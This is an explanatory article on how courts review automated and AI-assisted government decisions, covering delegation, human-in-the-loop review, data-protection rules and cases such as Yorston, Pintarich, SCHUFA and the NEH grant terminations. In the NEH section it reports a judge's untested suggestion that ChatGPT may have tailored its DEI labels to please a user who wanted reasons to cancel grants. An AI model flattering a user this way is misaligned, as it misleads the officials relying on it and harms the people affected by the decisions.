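# Judicial review of automated government decisions and its limits

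## What judicial review is and what automation changes

Judicial review is a court's check on whether a public body acted lawfully. If a ministry, council or police force refuses, fines or dismisses someone, that person can ask a judge to examine how it reached its decision, and the judge can set the decision aside. In an appeal, by contrast, a tribunal or higher court decides the matter afresh and can replace the original decision with its own. A reviewing court normally leaves the merits to the agency. If a benefits office acted unlawfully, it usually has to decide again, and it may lawfully refuse a second time.

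Public bodies now use automated systems to make or prepare many decisions. An automated system here means any software that makes a government decision or produces a score, flag or draft that an official acts on. Judges developed the rules of review for human officials, who can say what they were thinking. The same rules apply when software does part of the work, but they are harder to use.

### The grounds

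To win, a claimant must show that a decision had a recognised legal fault, not just that it was harsh or even mistaken. *AI and Public Law* (2025), a lecture to government lawyers by Lord Sales, a justice of the UK Supreme Court, groups these faults under illegality, procedural impropriety and irrationality, with proportionality as a further test in some cases. They can be broken down further as follows.

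| Ground | What the public body did wrong | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| No legal power | It did something that no law allows | A council with power to tow cars from the street tows one from a private drive |
| Improper purpose | It used a real power for the wrong end | An officer refuses a café a licence because the owner criticised the mayor |
| Wrong considerations | It ignored something it had to weigh, or weighed something it had to ignore | A housing officer ranks an applicant without opening the doctor's letter |
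| Improper delegation | Someone other than the person the statute names took the decision | A headteacher lets the school secretary choose which pupils to expel |
| Fettering | It applied a rule so rigidly that it never exercised the discretion the statute requires | A grants office rejects every late form, including one from a man who was in hospital |
| Unfair procedure | It did not hear the person affected, or had a stake in the result | A board cancels a taxi licence over a complaint the driver never saw |
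| Irrationality | It reached a result outside the range of reasonable responses | A school dismisses a teacher for having red hair |
| Disproportionality | It restricted a right more than its aim could justify | A town bans all street music to quiet one noisy corner |

Irrationality is one of the tests known together as reasonableness review, in which a court judges whether a decision is defensible, not whether it is right. How demanding these tests are depends on deference, the weight the court gives to the agency's own judgment.

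Software can produce most of these faults without anyone intending them. An official who follows a risk score in every case may be fettering their discretion. As Sales points out, an official who uses a score for a decision it was never meant to support may be relying on an irrelevant consideration. If no official looked at the case, a court has to ask whether the person named in the statute made a decision at all.

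### American and European routes

In the United States a claimant has two main routes, one of which is statutory. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a judge sets aside federal agency action that exceeds the agency's authority, skips a required procedure or is "arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion". The judge normally works from the record the agency had before it, much as an English judge would. States have their own versions of the Act.

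The other way to challenge a decision is under the Constitution. Procedural due process is the right to notice and a meaningful chance to respond before the state takes liberty or property. Substantive due process requires official action to be at least rationally related to a legitimate purpose. Equal protection limits the government's power to treat groups of people differently, but the Supreme Court generally requires proof that officials meant to discriminate, which is hard to prove when the unequal treatment comes from a dataset.

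American courts can strike down a statute that breaches the Constitution, whereas British courts must apply an Act of Parliament and can at most declare it incompatible with human rights. A more important difference for automated decisions is that a person in the United States who sues a city or a state official on constitutional grounds brings an ordinary civil lawsuit, with compulsory disclosure of documents and sworn questioning of witnesses. Houston's teachers brought such a lawsuit over a secret scoring system, while the defendant in *State v. Loomis* raised due process when challenging his criminal sentence.

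Europeans can also rely on the European Convention on Human Rights, which people in Britain can invoke in domestic courts through the Human Rights Act 1998. When a system uses personal data, claimants often rely on the right to respect for private life, and the court asks whether the interference had a proper legal basis and was proportionate. Data-protection law provides a separate way to challenge decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions made solely by automated means and entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved. Britain kept a version of the regulation after leaving the EU, but loosened the restriction in 2025. Because these rights concern the use of a person's data, a claimant can sometimes use them to challenge a decision that they could not challenge on any of the grounds in the table.

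### Four kinds of automated system

The simplest kind of automated system is a set of fixed rules in code. The British government's public register, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, lists a calculator that works out what care providers in England owe in fees. Anyone with the rules and the figures could redo the calculation by hand. Simple systems can still do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised false debts against welfare recipients, relied on little more than averaging their incomes.

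To build a statistical score, an analyst takes past cases, chooses some variables and calculates how strongly each one correlates with the outcome. Statewatch's *Over 1,300 people profiled daily by Ministry of Justice AI system* describes one example, the Offender Group Reconviction Scale. Staff enter a person's gender, type of offence, number of previous sanctions, and age at the first sanction and at the current conviction. The calculator returns a percentage chance of proven reoffending within one year and within two. Other predictors in the same assessment system start from that result, so an error in it can affect them too.

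With a machine-learned model, the software finds patterns in the data on its own, and often nobody can say how much any one variable contributed. But the *Violence in Prisons Estimator* of HMPPS, the English and Welsh prison and probation service, uses a type of learned model called an Explainable Boosting Machine, whose design lets a reader see what each input adds to the estimate. A judge therefore cannot tell whether anyone can follow a system just from knowing that it uses machine learning.

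Language models, the fourth kind, generate text from patterns learned from huge amounts of text. The British register lists an AI service that suggests wording for inspection reports on children's homes. A language model can also write a whole decision with fluent reasons, but those reasons are not guaranteed to match the process that led to the result.

### How much governments use them

The fullest official count comes from the United States, but it covers only AI, so it leaves out many systems of the first two kinds. Federal agencies reported 3,611 AI uses for 2025 and classed 445 of them as "high-impact", according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Government Executive puts the growth at 105%, from 1,757 uses the year before, while Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%, which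 implies a 2024 total of about 2,130. Some of the rise reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had mainly changed what it reported (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). Generative AI, the category that includes language models, has grown fastest. The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, found a ninefold increase between 2023 and 2024 at the agencies it examined.

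The 445 high-impact uses matter more for judicial review than the total, but that count may be too high or too low. It includes a voice bot for a veterans' call centre. It leaves out any use that an agency considers less than the "principal basis" for a decision, so a score that an official consults along with other papers may not count. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings study, told FedScoop that the definition was "extremely narrow". The inventory also does not cover the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, or the states and cities, and the scoring systems in *Loomis* and Houston were state and local ones. Agencies are supposed to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for their high-impact uses, which is information a claimant's lawyer would want. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation were missing some of the required information.

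Britain has no comparable total. A minister told Parliament in February 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), that no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation. Britain does have the register, which held 125 records when *Designing transparency for government AI* went online in 2026. By the end of 2025 government departments had published records for all the relevant tools they had identified as of March that year, but Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* notes that this excluded arm's-length bodies, the semi-independent agencies that deliver many public services. Local councils don't have to register anything. The 125 records also include mortgage calculators and help-desk chatbots, so the figure gives little indication of how many people a machine has scored or refused.

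### Three sources of opacity

A claimant who does find out about a system may still be unable to see how it works. Sales's earlier lecture, *Judicial Review Methodology in the Automated State* (2024), adopts the researcher Jenna Burrell's division of this opacity into three kinds. The first is secrecy, where a vendor or agency withholds how the system works. The second is the inability to read code, which nearly all judges share. The third is intrinsic opacity, which remains after full disclosure because the system is too complex for a person to follow.

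Disclosure solves the problem of secrecy. If the material is commercially sensitive, a court can limit disclosure to a "confidentiality ring", a named group of lawyers and experts, as courts already do in intellectual property and competition cases. Secrecy is likely to be common because contractors often help build these systems. They helped develop 72% of the fully operational federal AI uses whose developer Brookings could identify.

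A judge who cannot read code needs someone to explain it as well as disclosure. Intrinsic opacity is the hardest obstacle, because a court could have every one of a large model's millions or billions of numerical settings and still not know why one applicant scored badly. Disclosure is of some use even then, since test results and past outputs can show what a system tends to do when nobody can explain why. It also seems worthwhile for a court to establish early which obstacle it faces, because a claim that nobody can explain a system sometimes means that the vendor doesn't want to.

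### Why ordinary procedure fits badly

Judicial review claims are meant to be quick arguments about law. *The Administrative Court Judicial Review Guide 2025* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), the official manual for England and Wales, explains that a claimant must get the court's permission before having a full hearing. The evidence at that hearing is nearly always in writing, and judges allow cross-examination only in exceptional cases. If the judge cannot resolve a conflict in the written evidence, the court treats the disputed fact as unproved, which counts against the party who had to prove it. In a dispute over a system's accuracy, that party will usually be the claimant.

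The general rules on disclosing documents do not apply in judicial review. The court relies instead on the duty of candour, which requires the public body to explain all facts relevant to the challenge, including those that hurt its case. This works well when somebody inside the public body knows the facts. An agency that bought its software from a contractor may not know how the software works, so it can be entirely candid and still be unable to explain it to the court.

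Expert evidence needs the court's permission and, according to the manual, is seldom necessary or appropriate. One exception allows an expert to show that a decision rested on a serious technical error that a layperson would miss. Sales thinks challenges to automated decisions are likely to fit this exception, but the manual's wording is narrower than that suggests. The error has to be "incontrovertible", and the justification for admitting the evidence disappears if another qualified expert gives a rational opinion to the contrary. An agency with access to the vendor's engineers should rarely struggle to find such an opinion.

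Claimants must start a judicial review promptly, and no later than three months after the grounds for the claim arose. If the claim challenges a decision, time runs from the date of the decision, even if the claimant learned of it later. Bias in an opaque system may become visible only after enough decisions to reveal a pattern, and by then the first people it affected are out of time. Sales wants judges to be readier to extend the limit in such cases, which they have the power to do. But the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary manual, citing a 2025 Court of Appeal decision, states that claimants cannot justify delay by saying they were waiting for information from the public body that might improve their case, even though this is likely to be the real reason when the system is secret.

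Finally, review proceeds one claimant at a time. A mistake in an algorithm can affect everyone it processes, rather than just one caseworker's files. Yet the Administrative Court has no formal process for examining all the claims that involve the same algorithm together. Sales suggests picking pilot cases or borrowing techniques from group litigation. American civil courts already have class actions, which help with this problem.

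### The order of the questions

A court does best to start with the questions that could settle the case. For instance, if the agency had no power to automate the decision, nobody needs to argue about error rates.

1. Did the law allow a machine to make this decision, or to shape it?
2. If an official was formally in charge, did that official really decide?
3. What must the agency or its vendor disclose about the system, and to whom?
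4. Are the reasons given for the decision good enough?
5. How far should the court defer to the agency's judgment?
6. Does the system make errors or discriminate, and who has to prove it?
7. If something was unlawful, what should the court order, both for this claimant and for everyone else the system has processed?
8. What can the court still check when full disclosure and good experts leave the reasoning beyond any judge's grasp?

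## Whether the law allowed a machine to decide

An agency that used software to make a decision can argue that the law allowed it to. It can also argue that a court has nothing to review, because software that fills in a form or prints a letter does not decide anything. A judge has to address this second argument first, since it would end the case if it succeeded.

### Output that may not count as a decision

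The New Zealand courts encountered this defence in a dispute over conviction dates. In November 2023 Allan Yorston asked the Ministry of Justice for his convictions history report, which the Ministry's software compiles from the courts' case management system. The report gave the sentencing date for every conviction, because a software fault overwrote the conviction date when a court passed sentence. A related report that the courts produce had the same fault. It gave the result date of one case as 19 March 2007, the day of the conviction, until sentencing that August, when the result date changed to the sentencing date. Yorston believed officials had falsified his record, and he applied for judicial review.

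The High Court judge held that he had no jurisdiction because, in his view, filling in a report through software was "essentially mechanical" and so was neither a statutory decision nor any other use of public power. He relied on cases about regulators that had accepted applications for processing. In one, the regulator had no power to reject the application at that stage and only had to check that it fell within the scheme.

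The Court of Appeal disagreed. In *Yorston v Attorney-General*, Cull (2026), writing for the court, reasoned that the Ministry had adopted and ran the system and was ultimately responsible for its accuracy, and that police and judges used its data every day, including for sentencing. Producing the reports was therefore an exercise of executive power and "must be amenable to review". The court left for another case the question of how far review of mechanical decisions should go.

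Yorston still lost, because the Ministry had already corrected his report by deleting the column of conviction dates, and the court had nothing left to order. When the High Court ruled, the Ministry was still considering the underlying fault and had promised Yorston a tailor-made report if he ever needed another. An agency can apparently end a claim about a faulty system by fixing one person's output by hand. Cull called it concerning that two reports from the same system contained several errors, but the government's counsel could not explain them.

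It is unclear how much the ruling settles. The law firm Simpson Grierson argues in *Automation under review* that the Court of Appeal did not finally determine whether the reports are reviewable, because the appeal was moot and it did not need to. But when the Supreme Court of New Zealand refused Yorston a further appeal in July, in *Yorston v Attorney-General* (2026), it described the Court of Appeal as "finding" that they were. The firm has a point, since a statement that does not affect the result does not strictly bind later courts. Still, Cull expressly left open only the limits of review, and a New Zealand agency would now be unwise to rely on the word "mechanical".

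An Australian court had taken a narrower view in 2018, in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*. Pintarich owed a large tax debt and wanted the tax office to forgive the part that was interest. An officer keyed some details into a template, and the computer produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, described as including interest. Pintarich paid. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed the interest.

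Two of the three judges sided with the tax office. They held that a decision normally requires a person to reach a conclusion through a mental process and to express it in an outward act. The letter was an outward act, but the officer had never made up his mind to forgive the interest, so there was no decision for Pintarich to rely on. Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that the legal meaning of "decision" has to keep up with how agencies work, now that computers can make complex decisions without any human thought. He also objected to letting an agency send someone what looks like a decision and then disown it because of what an official had or hadn't been thinking. In his view, even if the letter contained an error, the tax office should have had to treat it as a decision. Australia's High Court declined to hear a further appeal.

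The majority's test works tolerably well for a clerical slip but gives an odd result for a fully automated system. If every decision needs a mental process, a program that refuses ten thousand applications overnight has made no decisions, and the people refused may be unable to use a statute that provides for review of "decisions". They could try other routes, such as asking a court to declare that the agency acted without power. But it seems perverse that an agency could make its conduct harder to challenge by removing the last human from the process. Kerr's approach avoids this, though it makes agencies undo some letters that nobody meant to send.

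*Yorston* and *Pintarich* conflict less than they appear to. Yorston wanted a court to correct an automated output, whereas Pintarich wanted to hold the agency to one. A court could consistently hold that printing a document is a reviewable use of public power and that nobody exercised a specific discretion to forgive interest by printing it.

### Handing on a statutory power

Once there is a decision to review, the court asks whether the right person made it. If a statute gives a power to a named person or body, that person or body must exercise it unless the statute allows someone else to. The legislature often chooses the decision-maker for their expertise or because they answer to voters. In *Barnard v National Dock Labour Board* (1953), the English Court of Appeal held that a port manager's suspension of some London dockers had no legal effect, because the power to discipline them belonged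 to a board, which could not pass it on.

The rule allows a decision-maker to have staff gather facts, do sums and make recommendations, so a court has to work out which part of the job the software did. A program that adds up the hours on a timesheet exercises no power that the statute gave to anyone, but one that determines whether someone is a "fit and proper person" to hold a licence probably does, because the statute requires a judgment and the program makes it. Systems that produce a score for an official to consider fall in between, and much depends on whether the official weighs the score or simply accepts it.

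Sales names one exception to the rule in English law, the *Carltona* doctrine, and notes that it is not quite delegation in the usual legal sense. It comes from a 1943 case in which a civil servant had requisitioned a factory under a power that belonged to the minister's department. The owners complained that the minister had never considered the matter personally. Lord Greene held that he did not have to. Ministers have too many functions to perform them all in person, so Parliament must expect their officials to act for them, and an official's decision is, constitutionally, the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for that decision and for any failure to choose a sufficiently senior official.

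British courts do not appear to have settled whether software can stand in for an official. The practical argument for allowing it is the one that persuaded Lord Greene in 1943. He accepted that a minister could not decide every case personally, and a department with millions of cases cannot put a civil servant on each one. But his reasoning was about responsible officials. A minister can question a civil servant, discipline them or move them to other work, and the civil servant can notice that a case is unusual and refer it upwards. None of this applies easily to a program, particularly one that a contractor built and nobody in the department understands. Courts also sometimes find that Parliament intended the minister to act personally. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from internment in the 1970s, because the statute required the Secretary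 of State to consider the detention order himself and a junior minister had made it.

*Carltona* concerns ministers and their departments, so it does not cover every public body. English councils depend mainly on the Local Government Act 1972, which lets them hand functions to a committee, a sub-committee, an officer or another council, but does not list software.

An agency could reply that it has delegated nothing, because the minister decided in advance by approving the program's rules and the computer only carries them out. This argument is plausible for fixed rules in code, but much less so for a learned model, because nobody approved the patterns that the model found. Even with fixed rules, an agency that argues this way may be admitting that it fettered its discretion. The argument is safest where the statute leaves no discretion, as with a fee that depends only on a published formula.

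### Statutes that make the output official

Legislatures can avoid the problem by authorising the computer directly. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, as long as one of the department's officers is responsible for operating it. Australia's Migration Act 1958 lets the minister arrange for computer programs to make certain decisions and treats each result as the minister's own. If the program was not working correctly, the minister can substitute a decision more favourable to the applicant.

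Germany's general rule is more cautious. Since 2017 its Administrative Procedure Act has let authorities issue a fully automated decision only if another law permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. This limits full automation to cases with a correct answer that someone else could check. The British and Australian provisions have no such general limit, so a judgment that no person made could be attributed to the minister.

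A provision that deems a program's result to be the minister's decision settles who decided, and should answer the *Pintarich* objection where it applies, but the decision may be unlawful in other respects. If the statute requires the minister to be "satisfied" that an applicant is honest, a court still has to decide what it means for a program to be satisfied. Such a provision also cannot make a calculation lawful if the statute never permitted it, which was the flaw in Robodebt.

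These provisions also give claimants an argument about statutes that lack them. If Parliament thought it needed section 2 before a computer could decide benefit claims, perhaps a computer cannot decide other matters without a similar section. The government can answer that Parliament was only removing doubt. The claimant's argument looks stronger for powers that call for judgment than for routine calculations, where hardly anyone would think express permission was necessary.

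### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, a federal trial judge in New York, McMahon, looked closely at who had decided to end more than 1,400 grants to scholars, writers and institutions. The judge ruled in May 2026 that the government had ended the grants, worth over $100 million, unlawfully. Congress gave the power to award these grants to the chairperson of the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), who normally must receive a recommendation from an expert council before acting.

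In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated recent grants as high, medium, low or "not applicable". Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Executive Office of the President. Neither had experience in government or in awarding grants.

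Fox searched for more grants to end among those the staff had marked "not applicable". He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He requested a yes or no with an explanation, all in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

ChatGPT returned "Yes" for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, an edition of the surviving inscribed laws of ancient Rome, and the digitisation of old Boston Pops concerts. It also returned "Yes" for discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences, but "No" for a project in which veterans and others in West Texas would discuss war literature. The two veterans' projects come close to a controlled comparison, and the different results considerably weakened the government's case.

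Fox copied the answers into the spreadsheets he sent to Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose explanations showed no link to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh refused, and Fox sent the termination notices from an account outside the agency, with McDonald's name typed at the bottom. Only about 40 grants from the Biden years remained.

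The government maintained that McDonald had made the decision, and he testified that he was "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not. McMahon found that Fox and Cavanaugh had decided, and called McDonald's name on the notices "a fig leaf". McMahon had earlier found that the claimants had not shown they were likely to win on this point. The government at first produced only 27 documents, none of which described DOGE's role or the use of ChatGPT. It produced about 3,700 more after a court order. Who decided is a question of fact, and a court can easily get it wrong if it has only the agency's official account.

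### What the court decided

One of the ruling's three grounds is that DOGE had no statutory authority. American courts accept this kind of claim only when no statute rules out review, no other procedure is available, and the officials plainly exceeded their powers. McMahon held that Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants. The president's orders gave it only an advisory role, as the government's lawyers had told the Supreme Court in another case.

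The judge also relied on the First Amendment, which protects free speech. NEH grants pay for private expression, so officials may not cancel them because they dislike the views involved. Many of the DEI labels were wrong, but this did not matter because the government had acted on the views it thought the grants supported. The judge further found that DOGE had penalised grants for their association with the Biden administration.

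On equal protection, McMahon held that the government had openly classified grants by protected characteristics, so the claimants did not have to prove a hidden motive. Fox had searched the descriptions for words such as "Tribal", "Immigrants" and "Gay". In hundreds of cases, ChatGPT's explanation gave the race, sex or other protected trait of a project's subjects as the reason for the label. When asked why a documentary about a massacre of Black Americans counted as DEI, Fox testified, "It's focused on a singular race." McMahon also held that the government's reasons would fail even the most lenient test.

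The court did not decide whether the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious", although some press reports said it did. The claimants had argued this under the Administrative Procedure Act, but two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 had cast doubt on whether ordinary federal courts can hear such claims about cancelled grants. McMahon left the issue undecided because winning on it would not have given the claimants any further relief. So the case is not authority on whether a one-line prompt to a chatbot is a rational way to make decisions, although McMahon's disapproval is clear from the opinion.

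The judge declared all the terminations without legal effect, ordered the government to rescind the notices and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay the money immediately. Her ruling does not bind other judges, and her view that she had jurisdiction is probably the part most open to challenge, given the Supreme Court's orders.

### How much turned on AI

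If Fox had given the same question to an intern instead of ChatGPT, DOGE would still have lacked authority over the grants. The First Amendment ground would also have held, because people chose the test of whether a project related to DEI, and NEH staff had applied much the same test by hand. The finding about the Biden administration did not involve ChatGPT. On equal protection, the claimants would still have had the keyword searches but would have lost some of their best evidence, the explanation ChatGPT wrote for each grant. An intern might have written only "yes" or "no", or might have known better than to give someone's race as the reason. A system that returned only a score would also have left the claimants with far less evidence.

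The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument", and held that when the government adopts AI-generated classifications in its official actions, they count as its own under the Constitution. This is hard to reconcile with the spirit of *Pintarich*, in which the tax office was not bound by a letter its own computer had produced. One difference is that Fox knew what the output was and used it, while the Australian officer never intended what the letter conveyed.

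The evidence for adoption was unusually strong. The government could not identify any grant that Fox had kept after disagreeing with ChatGPT's explanation, and he testified that he agreed with several of the labels. It is less clear how a court would rule if an official had read each file and sometimes departed from the output. The judge also suggested that ChatGPT might have inferred that its user wanted reasons to cancel grants and supplied them to please him. That is possible, but she cited no test of it, and her ruling did not depend on it.

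The case also leaves open whether McDonald could have used ChatGPT himself. If he had written the prompt, read the answers and signed the list, the argument about DOGE's authority would mostly not have applied. The constitutional objections and the judge's view that the NEH statute lets no one cancel grants wholesale on ideological grounds would have remained. But if McDonald had used a lawful test, such as whether grantees had filed their reports, nothing in the ruling would have barred him from using a chatbot to help.

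## Whether a human official really decided

The National Endowment for the Humanities lost partly because its chairman could not explain decisions that went out in his name. Agencies can usually give a better answer by pointing to an official who saw the score or draft, had the power to reject it and made the final decision. This arrangement is usually called a human in the loop, meaning that an official must consider the system's output before a decision takes effect. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court gave weight to the fact that a risk score was not determinative, and Houston's school district called its teacher scores one factor among several. Such statements are sometimes true, but the paperwork looks much the same when an official routinely accepts the system's output without considering it.

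### What turns on the answer

A claim of improper delegation depends largely on whether the official weighed the system's output or only passed it on. English courts have long applied this test to human advisers. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig gravel from good farmland. The housing minister's policy was to refuse such applications unless the agriculture minister dropped his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision. If officials never depart from an automated score, that score could likewise be the effective decision.

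Officials may still follow a general policy, and they can use a program to apply it. In *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1971), a government department refused to pay investment grants on any item costing less than £25. This excluded a firm that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each. The House of Lords upheld the policy because officials had been willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. So an official who agrees with the software every time has not necessarily fettered their discretion. The court has to ask whether an applicant with an unusual case could have changed the result.

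Sales suggests that relying on a system could be lawful if the official can show that their oversight was more than a token gesture, that they had the authority and competence to change the decision, and that they considered all the relevant data. He would also have courts examine whether the official considered how accurately the system performs in practice and how uncertain the link is between its inputs and its prediction. Few caseworkers could answer those last two questions for a single file, but an agency could answer them once in guidance to its staff, and a court might reasonably ask to see that guidance.

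### When the score is itself the decision

The leading ruling on data-protection law's restriction of solely automated decisions is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's highest court, the CJEU. Lawyers call it SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency what data it held on her. It told her her credit score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

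Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The CJEU held that the word "decision" covers the calculation of a score. The effect was significant because lenders drew "strongly" on the score, and a poor one led to refusal "in almost all cases". The court therefore treated the score as a decision in its own right. It also wanted to close the gap that would arise if only the lender had made a decision. SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score's logic to OQ, and the lender could not have explained it because it generally did not know it.

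The SCHUFA ruling treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, with exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include suitable safeguards. A public body will normally need to rely on such a law. The ruling seems to fit an agency that acts on a score from a contractor or another department. It fits less well if a tax office both scores people and decides their cases, because the gap in legal protection that worried the judges arose from having three parties. A claimant against the tax office would do better to argue that its final decision was itself solely automated.

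The CJEU set no threshold for strong reliance and, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, relied on the German court's description of how lenders behaved. The next case may well depend on whether 80% is close enough to "almost all". Still, the judges looked at what usually happened to people with poor scores, so they did not need to know what any loan officer was thinking.

Earlier in 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the role of human reviewers in cases that drivers brought against Uber and Ola. Biber (2024) reports in *Between Humans and Machines* that the court classed several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including the deactivation of drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the suspicions, but the court considered their involvement little more than symbolic.

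### Meaningful human involvement in Britain

Under Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act's rules on automated decisions came fully into force on 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets the government adjust the test, which courts will apply to the government's own departments. A minister can make regulations declaring that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and both Houses of Parliament must approve them.

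The intelligence services have an easier test to meet. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would apparently not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

A British claimant gains less than a German one from proving that no human was meaningfully involved in a decision. The Act generally permits solely automated decisions if the agency tells people about them, lets them make representations and contest the result, and has a human intervene on request. It keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. Police can withhold these safeguards for certain reasons, such as protecting an investigation, if they reconsider the decision as soon as practicable with meaningful human involvement. A decision that satisfies the Act may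 still be unlawful under the law on fettering because the official never exercised the discretion that another statute required.

The data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has drafted more detailed criteria in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under these criteria, the official should review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome, have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the relevant data. The official should do this for every person, so occasional spot checks are not enough. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as reviewing the decision. The agency should keep a record of what the official did.

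The draft also excludes some outputs from the rules. If a program only applies a simple rule that a person has set, such as which payment cards a shop accepts, the ICO regards the decision as the person's. An agency with a crude formula could try to rely on this exclusion, although the draft's examples of significant decisions include an automatic assessment of benefits that relies on profiling. A court might have to decide whether averaging someone's income, as Robodebt did, evaluates them or just applies a rule.

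### What a court can check

An agency's description of its own system is weak evidence that a human official decided. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* reports the regulator's finding that many employers called their recruitment software decision support, though often no human was meaningfully involved. Surveys have the same weakness because they record what managers believe or are willing to say about checking, and show little about whether the checks ever change a decision. In research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and only 2% reported no oversight.

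The official's authority is the easiest thing to examine. A judge can ask whether the official may depart from the software's output, whether the software can record a different result, and who has to approve the change. Sometimes the written policy gives the official complete discretion, but the software has no option for entering a different result.

The court can then look at what the official had to work with. Even a conscientious official who sees only a red flag and a name cannot weigh anything else. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from London's local-government technology body, describes proper review as timely, meaningful and competent. Competence depends on training, because officials who have not been told how often the system is wrong, or which cases it handles badly, have little basis for disagreeing with it.

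Targets can also make an official's formal power to disagree with the output impractical to use. Suppose an official must clear a fixed number of files each day, and departing from the output requires a form and a supervisor's signature, while agreeing requires one click. If managers also count each departure as an error, the official has good reason to agree. The fault then lies in the agency's instructions, and a claimant need not show that the official trusted the machine too much.

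### Three hundred files a day

If an official clears 300 flagged files in a working day of seven and a half hours, each file gets an average of 90 seconds, assuming no breaks. If the official overrides the system's recommendation in 1 file out of 200, that amounts to three overrides every two days.

An official who decides 300 files in seven and a half hours spends an average of 90 seconds on each. If each file contains 40 pages of medical evidence, the official cannot have read them all, whatever anyone claims in a witness statement. But 90 seconds may be enough to check whether two dates match. The official could also sensibly divide the time unevenly, spending 15 seconds on each of 280 simple files and 19 minutes on each of the other 20. The computer's access logs would show which pattern is closer to what happened, and whether anyone opened the claimant's own file.

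A court can learn little from the override rate until it knows how often the system is wrong. The table shows what 1.5 overrides a day would mean at three error rates, on the generous assumption that every override corrects a mistake.

| Share of flags that are wrong | Wrong flags per day | Share the official corrects, at most | Wrong flags left standing, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 | 100% | 0 |
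| 2% | 6 | 25% | 4.5 |
| 10% | 30 | 5% | 28.5 |

The official may be doing the job perfectly if the top row applies, but the review is close to useless if the bottom row does. The agency could find out which applies by giving a random sample of flagged files to experienced staff who cannot see the system's output. If they disagreed with 20 of 200 flags, the true share of wrong flags would probably be between about 7% and 15%. Even at 7%, the official would be missing more than nine in ten mistakes.

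One way to test whether an official is exercising judgment is to add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the official catches. Another is to compare officials. If the agency assigns files at random and one official overrides 5% of the recommendations while another overrides none, the second may not be exercising judgment, although the first could equally be overriding good recommendations.

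If the paperwork for an override takes 20 minutes, each override uses up the time for about 13 other files. A court could reasonably infer from this and a strict target that the agency did not want officials to disagree, but not that the official failed to think about the claimant's case, since that file may have been one of the 20 that received 19 minutes.

### Experiments on people who receive advice

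Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to rely on a machine's prompts instead of looking for information and checking it. Kate Goddard and colleagues reviewed 74 papers in 2012 and called it a fairly robust effect across fields. Much of this research concerned pilots and doctors, who were used to reliable equipment, so government caseworkers may behave differently.

In three Dutch experiments with 2,854 participants, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested whether people are more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board deciding whether to renew teachers' contracts. They saw a written evaluation of each teacher and a numerical prediction of future performance. The researchers told some that an algorithm had produced the number and others that a human expert had. In the first two studies,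 participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the third, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm. That study took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authorities had used an algorithm to flag childcare-benefit claimants, partly by nationality. The researchers thought the scandal had made officials wary.

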